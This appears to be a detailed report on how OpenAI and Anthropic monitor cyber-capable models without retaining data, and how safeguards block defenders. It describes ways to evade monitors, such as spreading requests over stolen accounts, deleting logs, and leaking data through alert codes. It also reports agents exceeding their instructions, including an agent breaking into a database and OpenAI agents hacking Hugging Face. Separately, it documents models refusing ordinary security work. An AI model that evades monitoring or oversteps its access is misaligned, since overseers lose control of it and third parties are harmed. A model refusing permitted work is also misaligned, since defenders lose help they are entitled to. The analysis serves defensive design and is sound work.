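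| **Cloud support** | OpenAI's API; the preview named no storage services | Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud; Microsoft Foundry planned |
| **Availability** | Approved API customers | Public beta for eligible customers |

Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", but staff time could cost more. If the hospital gets ten alerts a week and each takes 45 minutes to investigate, its security team would spend about one working day a week on them. These figures are invented, because neither company has said how many alerts a typical customer should expect.

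### How far each system had got by December 2026

OpenAI planned to start introducing PSP in September, after tests with early customers. Those customers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. By the end of November, PSP had become part of the set-up for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted security model. If a GPT-6 Cyber project uses ZDR, the customer must also set up PSP, according to OpenAI's help page. Approval for Daybreak does not include ZDR, so the hospital would need to arrange ZDR separately.

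OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation refers readers to an appendix of the paper, but a search found no public copy. The Next Web had pointed out that, until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that it traces patterns without its staff reading the text.

Anthropic opened the EFS beta on 23 November, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. A day later, Anthropic still said on its page about its most capable models that it would introduce EFS in phases, and EFS was not yet generally available. A slow attack is easiest to hide among customers still using Fable under the temporary ZDR exemption, because Anthropic has no archive of their requests to search for longer patterns.

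### A stolen account, hour by hour

Suppose malware takes over the analyst's laptop after she has signed in, and a thief uses her account to prepare an attack on a bank. He asks the model three questions that each look like routine security research. The times below are invented, and those for the monitor are optimistic.

| Time | What happens | What the hospital learns | What the provider learns |
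|---|---|---|---|
| **09:00** | The thief asks about a flaw in software the bank uses | Nothing, since the analyst often asks such questions | One request with a moderate risk score |
| **11:00** | He asks how to keep remote access to a server | Nothing | Another moderate score |
| **14:00** | He asks which security tools would notice him | Nothing | A third moderate score |
| **15:00** | The monitor reads the three requests together and raises an alert | The category of misuse and which conversations to read | Category and severity under PSP, or an alert and metadata under EFS |
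| **16:00** | The hospital's team reads the conversations and phones the analyst | She did not write them, and the target is a bank | Nothing new |
| **16:30** | The hospital ends the session and reports the theft | How the thief got in, if it can find the malware | Whatever the hospital chooses to share |

The hospital can investigate this better than OpenAI or Anthropic could, because it can ask the analyst where she was at 9 o'clock and knows that nobody hired her to test a bank. It could also better judge an agent that had entered the patient database during an overnight test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that EFS also checks for this kind of behaviour, such as an agent exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

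The bank is in a worse position because its name appears only in the conversations, so the provider does not know whom to warn. If Anthropic kept the text under its ordinary 30-day rule, an approved reviewer could read the bank's name soon after the alert. With EFS, the bank has to wait for the hospital to read the alert. An alert that arrived at 6 pm on a Friday might sit unread until 9 am on Monday, giving the thief another 63 hours.

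OpenAI could suspend the account at 15:00 based on the category and severity alone. That would stop the thief sooner, but an authorised test could produce the same signal, and the hospital would then lose access mid-test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how PSP would handle false positives.

A more careful thief could steal accounts at three hospitals and ask one question from each, so that each hospital stored one innocent-looking conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to catch misuse spread across accounts, but they do not explain in their announcements whether the software can compare text that belongs to different customers. The providers still have login data and risk scores from all three accounts, and these might link the accounts if the thief reused an internet address.

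### What the customer still has to take on trust

ZDR describes what the provider keeps, but under EFS or ZDR with PSP, a readable copy still exists elsewhere. Under EFS, a hospital whose conversations used to disappear after each request now has to protect a 30-day archive, which may contain passwords and details of unpatched flaws.

The monitoring software also has to read this archive in plain text. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" does not mean "our systems can't see it". The hospital can withdraw its encryption key if it loses confidence in the provider. But the key can't stop the monitoring software from sending out more than it should, because the hospital has allowed it to decrypt the files.

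How much an alert could leak depends on its format. If each alert consists of one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, only 100 alerts are possible, so a single one can't contain a patient's name or a working exploit. Software built to leak data could still use each alert as a code for one character and send a 12-character password in 12 alerts, though the hospital might notice the burst. A free-text field could leak far more in a single alert. OpenAI says its alerts give a category and severity, which sounds close to the safe format. Accounts of EFS describe what Anthropic receives more loosely, as an alert and metadata, so a customer should ask for the full list of fields.

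Even an alert that works as intended reveals some information. If OpenAI learns that a law firm's account has triggered a severe malware alert, it may be able to guess what one of the firm's clients is dealing with.

Both companies also decide what counts as misuse. DeepLearning.AI objected that neither had published its specific criteria. A criminal could use published criteria to stay just below the limit, but a customer that doesn't know the criteria can't predict which conversations the software will flag, or check that the provider hasn't begun looking for something else.

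OpenAI makes a few exceptions. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps suspicious images for manual review even under ZDR or PSP. Private Retention also allows human review where the law requires it, which may refer only to such images. If it also covers court orders for text, OpenAI would need either the customer's help or some way to decrypt the logs, and having a way to decrypt them would be hard to reconcile with its August statement about keys.

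DeepLearning.AI raised the related question of whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held by its customers. Neither company had answered it. Either way, a court could order the hospital itself to hand over records it controls.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customer-led review works badly if the reviewer is also the suspect. Suppose a criminal gang sets up a security firm, passes the provider's checks and uses EFS. The Safety Case goes to the gang, which replies that it was carrying out an authorised test. An honest testing firm would give the same reply, and without the text, Anthropic has little basis for telling the two apart.

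A provider could still act on repeated alerts. Ten severe alerts in a month are more worrying than one, but an active red team might also produce ten. It would be better to ask for evidence after a certain number of severe alerts, such as a few relevant conversations and confirmation from the target's owner. OpenAI already lets customers share text to support an appeal or an investigation. If OpenAI made this a condition of continued access for customers who reached the limit, those below it could keep their text private.

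Safety Retention gives OpenAI another way to investigate, though the company says it will notify the customer in advance. The notice is fair to an honest customer, but it would also warn a criminal before OpenAI had collected any readable evidence.

A customer that controls its own storage may also be able to delete records. Someone inside the hospital could delete their own conversations before the next scan, or a thief with an administrator's login could delete both the conversations and the Safety Case. The provider's real-time checks would already have run, but the evidence connecting the requests would be gone. The provider could still notice that records were missing. If it billed the hospital for 2,100 requests last month and the scanner found only 1,900, someone should have to explain the difference.

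An honest customer can also ignore an alert. Its team may be too busy, or its lawyers may worry that writing to Anthropic about a criminal employee would expose the company to a lawsuit. Anthropic's September announcement gave no deadline for responding to a flag and no penalty for not responding. OpenAI's developer documentation makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its rules, but this term helps only if OpenAI finds out that someone has broken the rules.

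The two systems are therefore safest for customers the provider has good reason to trust, where the likely problem is a stolen account or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. Both companies restrict the systems to approved or eligible organisations. If they later open them to any customer who asks, they will need to do more about an alert than ask for the customer's opinion.

### Isolated hardware, outside audits and tamper-evident logs

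Some of these problems have technical remedies. One is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't normally read. It relies on remote attestation, which could work as follows for a monitoring system:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the monitoring software it is running and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
2. The hospital's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
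3. If they match, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its conversations.

The hospital would then know exactly which software was reading its text, and the provider couldn't secretly swap in another version. Someone would still have to inspect the code so that the hospital knew what the approved version does. Each update also changes the fingerprint, and if the hospital took a month to approve a new version, the old one would miss any kind of attack the provider had discovered since.

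According to Metz, OpenAI has an early test of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its model is processing them. Any monitor would have to work inside the same protected environment as the model. Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, and can be audited. The abstract lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference sets out design principles for running models in isolated hardware, but Anthropic has not announced this as part of EFS.

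DeepLearning.AI noted shortly after the PSP preview that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the largest US banks, helped Anthropic decide what automated review could see and when a human might look. Their advice is useful evidence that EFS meets the needs of large banks, but they were prospective customers, and customers outside the group can't read what they checked.

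The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* discusses an outside audit of Meta's Private Processing system for messaging by the security company Trail of Bits. The auditors found that a malicious server could give particular users distinctive encryption keys and so work out who had sent a request. The fault was in how the system hid the sender, which isolated hardware alone would not fix. Apple guards against this attack by publishing its keys in a public log, where anyone can check that all users are getting the same ones.

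An auditor of PSP or EFS could feed the system a mix of planted attacks and harmless conversations, then record all the data that left it. The test would give customers evidence that the signal is as narrow as the company claims. The public would also get a measured detection rate for attacks spread over several requests, which it now lacks.

A tamper-evident log would deal with deleted records. Each time the provider passed a conversation to the customer's storage, it would calculate a new fingerprint:

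*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes unpredictably if the text changes. Every fingerprint depends on all the records before it, so the provider would need to keep only the latest fingerprint, which contains no readable text. If someone edited or removed record 40 out of 100, the scanner would calculate a different final fingerprint, which would show that the archive had been altered.

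The log could not restore record 40, and it would have to allow for legitimate deletion after 30 days, for example by keeping the fingerprints of expired records. But it would let a provider treat tampering as grounds for suspension without reading the customer's text. Neither company mentioned such a log when it announced its system, although EFS customers control an ordinary audit log of access to their files.

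## When monitoring blocks legitimate defenders

When attackers are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong, and the share of wrong flags grows as attackers become rarer. For example, if 100 of a million sessions are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts are correct.

The general formula is:

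share of alerts that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table applies the formula to the same million sessions, using invented rates.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
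| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching every attacker would hardly change the result, because the false alerts come from the 999,900 legitimate sessions. Reducing the share of legitimate sessions wrongly flagged to 0.1% raises the share of correct alerts to about 9%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate session in 10,000.

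Whether a provider should block automatically on such alerts depends on how much a wrongful block harms the user. If each one delays a user by five minutes, the 9,999 false alerts waste about 833 hours, or just under nine hours for each malicious session stopped. That delay is justified if the malicious sessions would have led to attacks on hospitals. If each alert instead suspended an account for a day, the provider would lock out about 105 legitimate users for every malicious one. Staff could not check every alert first, because at ten minutes each that would take almost 1,700 hours.

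The false alerts are also unevenly distributed. As with Fable 5's fallback rate, a low average can hide a much higher rate for security work, so a provider could truthfully report a false-alert rate of 1% while the hospital's analyst is blocked repeatedly throughout the day.

### Blocks that security workers have reported

In spring 2026, AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, asked Claude Code to explain part of a worm called Shai-Hulud. The worm steals developers' credentials and looks for AI coding tools, including Claude Code, on the victim's computer. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. The researcher wanted to know which files the worm searched and where it sent the stolen data. Defenders need these details to detect the worm, though a criminal might also want them to copy it.

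Complaints became more common when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. The TechCrunch article *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) was the original report on security researchers' reactions. In it, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, IBM's security research group, said that Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of Tolmo, also quoted in the article, complained about blocks on secure coding and triggers that seemed to work like keywords.

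Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine incident response and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that other users had trouble with requests unrelated to security.

These accounts show that the blocks happened and what kinds of work they interrupted, but not what share of requests was blocked, because people whose requests went through had little reason to post about it.

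The best-known case came in July, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, SC Media reported. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers.

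Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) did not name the model that failed, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* named Claude Opus and Fable.

### Cisco Talos on delayed incident response

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) presents the Hugging Face case as a warning to every security team that relies on hosted models. Bianco, who works for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, argues that a refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, and that in a live incident the intruder can use the lost time. Attackers avoid the delay by choosing models that don't refuse. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business, but most organisations could not.

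Bianco also thinks defenders now have less reason to put up with interruptions from hosted models. A few months earlier, these models were far enough ahead to justify the interruptions, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

He explains convincingly how a refusal causes delay, but the evidence for the size of the delay is thin. He writes that switching to GLM-5.2 slowed Hugging Face's response but does not say by how much. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The case supports keeping a second model ready more strongly than it supports any general estimate of lost time.

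The delay could be worse in an automated investigation, where nobody may be watching when a request fails. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that a refusal can halt such an investigation until a person steps in, and that an attacker might disrupt one on purpose. For example, an intruder could leave text in a log file that resembles a request for malware. A classifier that checks everything the model reads might then block the hospital's investigation.

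### Measured refusal rates

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports one of two published tests of how often models refuse defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused or evaded 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

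The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings safer), 34.3% about malware analysis and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Even a modest refusal rate matters in a long investigation. If a model had a 12.2% chance of refusing each request, independently of the rest, a ten-step investigation would have a 73% chance of at least one refusal. In practice refusals cluster by subject, so the chance would be higher for a malware investigation and lower for a search through ordinary logs.

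The true refusal rates in this test are probably lower than reported. Software counted the refusals, and in a sample of 200 answers it classed 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classed 35% as refusals. A careful provider would also hesitate over some of the prompts, such as a request for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The models tested are now two years old.

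*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 430 known software flaws and hacking exercises. The researchers made three requests about each: find and explain the flaw, write a minimal demonstration of it, and write a working exploit. Security experts rated each demonstration on a four-level scale, with higher levels for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. The researchers treated explanations and the two lower levels of demonstration as safe, and everything else as risky.

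Five of the seven hosted models refused every risky request, but they refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones too. The table shows how often models refused to write demonstrations.

| Model | Lower-risk demonstrations refused | Higher-risk demonstrations refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol** | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 93.0% | 75.8% |
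| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| **GLM 5.3 (open-weight)** | 0% | 0% |

None of the hosted models was good at telling the two kinds of demonstration apart, and Opus 4.8 refused the safer kind more often than the other. But a provider whose policy bans all demonstrations would refuse the safer kind even with a better detector. Such a policy alone would produce a 27% refusal rate on the safe requests, which explains nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's 28%. Astra explained flaws in 425 of 430 cases. Opus 5.5 refused 62% of the safe requests, including nearly half of those to find and explain a flaw, which is ordinary code review.

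The label "safe" is uncertain. Two experts rating the same demonstration agreed on whether it was safe only 82% of the time. The test also counted a fallback to a weaker model as a refusal, although that model might still have given the user a useful answer.

The providers' filters and fallbacks caused 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals, and the models themselves caused the rest. A provider can therefore change most of these outcomes without retraining the model.

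Some blocks came very late. GPT-5.6 Terra processed an average of 367,000 tokens before a refusal, while almost all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate. In 12 refused runs, Terra or Opus 4.8 had already left a working demonstration or exploit in its files. A late block can waste a defender's time and still leave an attacker with the result.

Neither test measures how often providers wrongly block real customers. A provider could estimate this by having experts review a random sample of blocked requests, with the customers' permission. It could then publish the results for security work separately.

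### Which remedies work

Telling the model that the work is authorised seems to be a poor way to avoid refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that prompts with such a statement had a 21.8% refusal rate, compared with 11.6% for prompts without one. When they removed the statement from the prompts that had it, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7%. One possible reason is that models learn to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make false ones.

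Saebo and colleagues got mixed results when they added a sentence describing the user as, for example, a student, a company's security engineer or a penetration tester. Every version lowered Opus 5.5's compliance with safe requests, from 53% to as low as 37%. The student version cut GPT-5.6 Terra's correct refusals of risky requests from 55% to 21%. Providers have good reason to ignore such claims because anyone can type them.

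The evidence for verified access is better. AppSec Santa describes applying to Anthropic's CVP at noon and getting approval by 3:27 pm. The same question about the worm then got a full answer. This is the experience of one person, who reconstructed the original prompt from memory, but Anthropic's own benchmark also showed fewer blocks at higher tiers.

Even after approval, the classifiers may block permitted work, or an administrator may not have turned the access on. According to Anthropic, access to Mythos through a cloud platform starts about five business days after approval. A hospital that first applies during a break-in may therefore get access too late, so it should apply in advance.

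Narrower rules can help people who never apply for special access. The 60% drop in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 may be an example, if many of the earlier blocks were mistakes. A provider could also narrow the rules for specific products. Help Net Security reported that Claude Enterprise customers outside CVP can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws.

Saebo and colleagues' results suggest where a narrower rule could draw the line. They gave open-weight models finished demonstrations and asked for exploits. With a demonstration from the riskiest level, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. They found that usefulness jumped between the second and third levels, which supports allowing the lower two, but the sample was small, with 25 tasks at those two levels combined.

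A clear block message helps a user decide what to do next. AppSec Santa describes learning about CVP from a link in the refusal. Fable's original notice was less helpful because it said safety measures had flagged the message for "cybersecurity or biology topics" without specifying which. There seems to be no published test of whether clearer messages save users time.

Falling back to a second model helps only if that model will do the work. It may be adequate when an analyst wants a log explained, but it may achieve little when the analyst needs a flaw demonstrated. Opus 4.8, Fable's substitute, refused 93% of even the lower-risk requests for demonstrations in the test.

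### Appeals and the correction of mistakes

An appeal takes too long to help a defender whose request is blocked during a break-in, but it can correct a decision about an account. At Anthropic, a rejected CVP applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it does not mention an independent reviewer in its instructions. OpenAI lets customers appeal some suspensions to its support team. Neither company appears to publish how many appeals it receives, how long they take or how many succeed.

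An analyst whose suspension is lifted on appeal may keep getting refusals if her account still has a high risk rating. The provider should also correct the rating and add the wrongly blocked request to the examples it uses to test the next version of its classifier.

For emergencies, a hospital and a provider could agree in advance on a named contact who can have a block reviewed at any hour. Bianco wants to let security teams temporarily remove some safeguards themselves. That would be faster, but an attacker who had taken over an administrator's account could remove them too.

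### Testing the work before an incident

A security team can find many of these problems in advance. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings from Anthropic and OpenAI on a log analysis task. No combination was clearly best, and more reasoning sometimes lowered the score. Talos advises teams to build a set of cases from their own work, run each several times, and record the cost, the time, and how often they get a usable answer.

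The test cases need to include real attack material. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns teams not to assume that their tools will work on such material, and a test with tidy examples would have missed Hugging Face's problem. The test also needs enough cases, because even if 60 varied requests all go through, the true refusal rate could still be about 5%. The team would also have to repeat the test when the provider updates its classifiers.

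Talos's study is good evidence that results differ between models and settings, but it doesn't show that teams recover faster from attacks if they test beforehand. Hugging Face recommends having a vetted model ready on the organisation's own infrastructure, which would also keep credentials in the logs inside the organisation. A small hospital may not have the staff or hardware for this.

### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

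Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer at the security company Aisle, believes that restrictions on cyber-capable AI models hold back legitimate defenders. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she argues that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because they can't judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how someone would exploit it. Defenders are short of time, staff and tools, and they have to follow budgets and purchasing rules that don't constrain criminals. She compares the restrictions to 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

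Baloo expects small companies and public institutions to suffer most. If a model refuses to help, a large bank can hire more analysts, but a small hospital may have been relying on the model because it could not hire enough of them. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders made a related argument when the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June. Their protest suggests that many defenders found Fable useful despite its blocks.

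Baloo also gives the case for restrictions. A capable model can give people expertise that would otherwise take years to acquire, so the main worry is the many people who could now attempt a serious attack, more than the skilled government hacker. Restrictions won't stop a determined group, but they can make attacks harder, slow the spread of new techniques and give defenders time to repair flaws. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, IBM engineer Jeff Crume similarly considers safeguards worthwhile, though he expects companies to keep losing ground to people who get around them.

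The reply is strongest for attackers who can't easily use another model, and that group may be shrinking. The three open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' test succeeded on 59–64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. The researchers used the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access, so an attacker would not need special hardware. However, the models worked on known flaws and published exercises, some of which may have been in their training data. The agents also had a prepared test environment, and a beginner might struggle to attack a real hospital with the same model.

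Baloo thinks governments should ask whether a tool's total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage it gives attackers. Measuring this would require data on both groups:

- **Attackers.** Researchers could ask beginners to break into a test network, giving some of them a hosted model with safeguards, some the same model without safeguards, and some the best open-weight model. If the first and third groups did equally well, with the second far ahead, the safeguards would be holding back something that attackers could not get elsewhere.
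- **Defenders.** Experienced teams could respond to simulated break-ins with and without the safeguards, at ordinary and verified access levels. The researchers would record how long each team took to remove the intruder.
- **Real use.** Providers could publish wrongful-block rates for security work, and victims' investigators could record which models attackers used and whether they had switched after a block.

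The last figure could considerably change the balance between attacks prevented and hours lost. In the example at the start of this section, legitimate users lost just under nine hours for each of the 95 malicious sessions blocked. If 80 of those attackers completed the same attack with an open-weight model, the blocks would have prevented only 15 attacks, and legitimate users would have lost about 56 hours for each one. Preventing a ransomware attack on a hospital may still justify that loss, unless some of those hours were lost by a hospital trying to stop such an attack.

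## Monitoring through cloud platforms and vendors, and where it ends

Many organisations use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or hire a security firm that uses one on their behalf. These intermediaries then hold some of the information needed to spot misuse. The cloud platform may have the prompts, for example, while only the security firm knows who its client is.

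The table compares the main arrangements, including an open-weight model that the user runs without any of these companies.

| Arrangement | Who knows the end user | Who holds the records | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account with Anthropic** | Anthropic knows the organisation; the organisation knows which employee is typing | Anthropic | Anthropic or the organisation |
| **CVP on Google's Agent Platform** | As above; Google also knows the cloud account | Anthropic receives data through Google | Anthropic, Google or the organisation |
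| **CVP on Amazon Bedrock with EFS** | As above, with Amazon in Google's place | The organisation, in its own cloud storage | Anthropic, Amazon or the organisation |
| **CVP on Microsoft Foundry** | As above, with Microsoft in Google's place | Anthropic requires retention, but its CVP instructions do not name the company that keeps the text | Anthropic, Microsoft or the organisation |
| **Security firm working for a client** | The firm | The provider or cloud platform has the prompts; the firm has the contract and the report | The provider can cut off the firm; the firm can drop the client |
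| **Security product built on a model** | The product's vendor | The provider or cloud platform has the prompts; the vendor has the customer list | The provider can cut off the vendor; the vendor can cut off one customer |
| **Open-weight model on the user's own computer** | Only the user | Only the user | Nobody else |

### What changes on each cloud platform

Suppose the hospital group buys Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform and wants fewer blocks under CVP. Anthropic requires the administrator to turn on data sharing for each model in each location the hospital uses, so the administrator must turn it on twice for a model running in two regions. Anthropic can then monitor the hospital's security work even though Google runs the service.

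Amazon does not share Bedrock customers' prompts with outside developers, and CVP on Bedrock requires EFS instead. Anthropic said in October that CVP normally requires human review of automated safety flags, and that Bedrock did not yet support such review. AWS describes reviews by Amazon's own staff for some models, so Anthropic may have meant that these reviews did not yet meet CVP's needs.

Until EFS became available, Anthropic limited CVP on Bedrock to organisations with a data retention exemption, so the only Bedrock customers with looser safeguards were those allowed to leave the fewest records. The EFS beta, which opened in November, should give eligible customers another route. A hospital that can't join the beta could use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic offers all three CVP tiers without requiring EFS.

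On all these platforms, the customer has to link its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal. An administrator proves that the customer controls the account by running a command or creating a special role in it. Anthropic then knows which organisation is behind the account, even where it can't read the prompts, but not which employee is using the model.

On OpenAI's own API, the analyst turns on Daybreak for a request, but on Bedrock she calls a separately named model, which is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red. The hospital can use AWS's permission settings to let only its testers call these models. Neither belongs to the GPT-6 generation, which approved customers can get directly from OpenAI.

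Splitting information between companies can delay a response. If a thief took over the hospital's Bedrock account, Amazon might see a login from an unfamiliar country, while Anthropic might get an alert about suspicious security work. Each could have an innocent explanation, but someone who saw both would have good reason to phone the hospital at once.

### A security firm working for a client

Suppose a smaller hospital has no security team and hires a testing firm to attack its file-transfer server. OpenAI said in April that it would reach smaller operators of critical infrastructure, like this hospital, through intermediaries, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

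It now does so through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which it expanded on 10 August. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* counts sixteen named partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. They can use Daybreak Blue or Red in their work for clients, but the clients get no access to the models. The hospital's test might go like this:

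1. The hospital and the firm agree in writing which server the firm may attack, and on which dates.
2. A tester at the firm describes the server to the model and asks for an exploit. The provider checks this request under the firm's account.
3. The tester runs the exploit and confirms that it works.
4. The firm's staff review the results and write a report explaining how to repair the flaw.
5. The hospital reads the report without ever having sent the model a prompt.

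A dishonest hospital employee who wants to use the model to attack a bank would therefore have to persuade a professional tester to do it. The provider also has fewer organisations to vet. If the firm has 200 clients, the provider can check one company closely instead of 201.

But the provider has to rely on the firm to check the clients. The prompts may contain the server's address, but they can't show whether the person who signed the contract had authority over that server. A criminal could pose as the hospital's IT manager and hire the firm to break in for him.

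A testing firm's ordinary work also looks a lot like a criminal campaign. If someone suddenly used the hospital's own account to target 30 unrelated organisations, the provider would have good reason to suspect that the account had been stolen. A busy testing firm might target that many every month, so a thief using its account would be harder to notice. The group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign pretended to work for security firms, and a stolen account at a real firm would have made that claim more convincing.

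OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight among the safeguards that an engagement can include. A defined scope would help OpenAI only if the partner shared it. The partner could do this without naming the client, by giving each job a code and a list of permitted addresses and dates. OpenAI's software could then flag requests about any other target.

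Help Net Security points out that no fixed set of safeguards applies to every job, and that the contract determines which ones a client gets. Before it signs, the hospital should therefore ask which safeguards are included and whether its test would stop if OpenAI suspended the firm because of another client.

The provider also can't control what the client does with the findings. If other hospitals use the same file-transfer software, a report on a new flaw could help someone attack them. The firm can reduce this risk by leaving the working exploit out of the report and telling the software's developer about the flaw.

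### Services and products with looser safeguards

Anthropic sorts work for outside customers by how much influence the customer has over the model. A job like the hospital's test would be a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. To get approval, the firm has to explain how the service runs and name a company officer who signs off on it. Each service needs its own approval, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

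In a constrained product, the vendor's software operates the model, and the customer can't write prompts or see the model's raw answers. A hospital, for example, might press a button to scan its own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic accepts these products only for Defense Access and only with data retention turned on. The retention rule probably exists partly because nobody at the vendor reviews each result before the customer gets it.

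The customer still chooses what to scan. A criminal could submit a bank's software and get a list of places to attack, or hide instructions to the model in the code. The vendor can make this harder by asking for proof that customers own the code. Anthropic would see the scan under the vendor's account, so it would probably need the vendor's help to find the criminal.

Anthropic classes any other customer-facing product, such as a security chatbot that customers can question freely, as unconstrained. It does not yet accept applications for these products. If it did, anyone who got past the vendor's checks could use the looser safeguards, and Anthropic might know nothing about those users.

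Anthropic avoids this problem on some platforms built on Claude. The platform gives its customer an enrolment link, and the customer signs in to Anthropic's portal and applies for Defense Access or Red Team Access. Anthropic can then verify the customer directly, although the customer's requests still pass through another company's software.

OpenAI's partners can also build its models into products. When the programme began in June, they could build in GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, but only the partners had direct access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not distinguish between products that let customers prompt the model and those that don't. Anthropic's rules are clearer about how much control a customer may have.

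### Open-weight models and the shrinking gap

None of these arrangements helps when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer can't log or block their requests or take back their copies. If they rent access from a hosting company instead, that company could monitor them much as Amazon monitors Bedrock. But they can look for a host that doesn't, or buy the hardware to run the model themselves.

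How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted models on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

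The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

The seven-month figure comes from a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used few scenarios. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so the results may somewhat understate their ability. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

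Suppose a hosted model finds a flaw in the hospital's file-transfer software in January. Given the gap, an open-weight model might be able to find it between May and August. A repair in April would probably be in time, but if the hospital waits until September, attackers will have had one to four months to use the flaw. Because the gap is measured on tests, it can't predict when a model will find a particular flaw, but it gives a rough idea of how fast defenders need to work.

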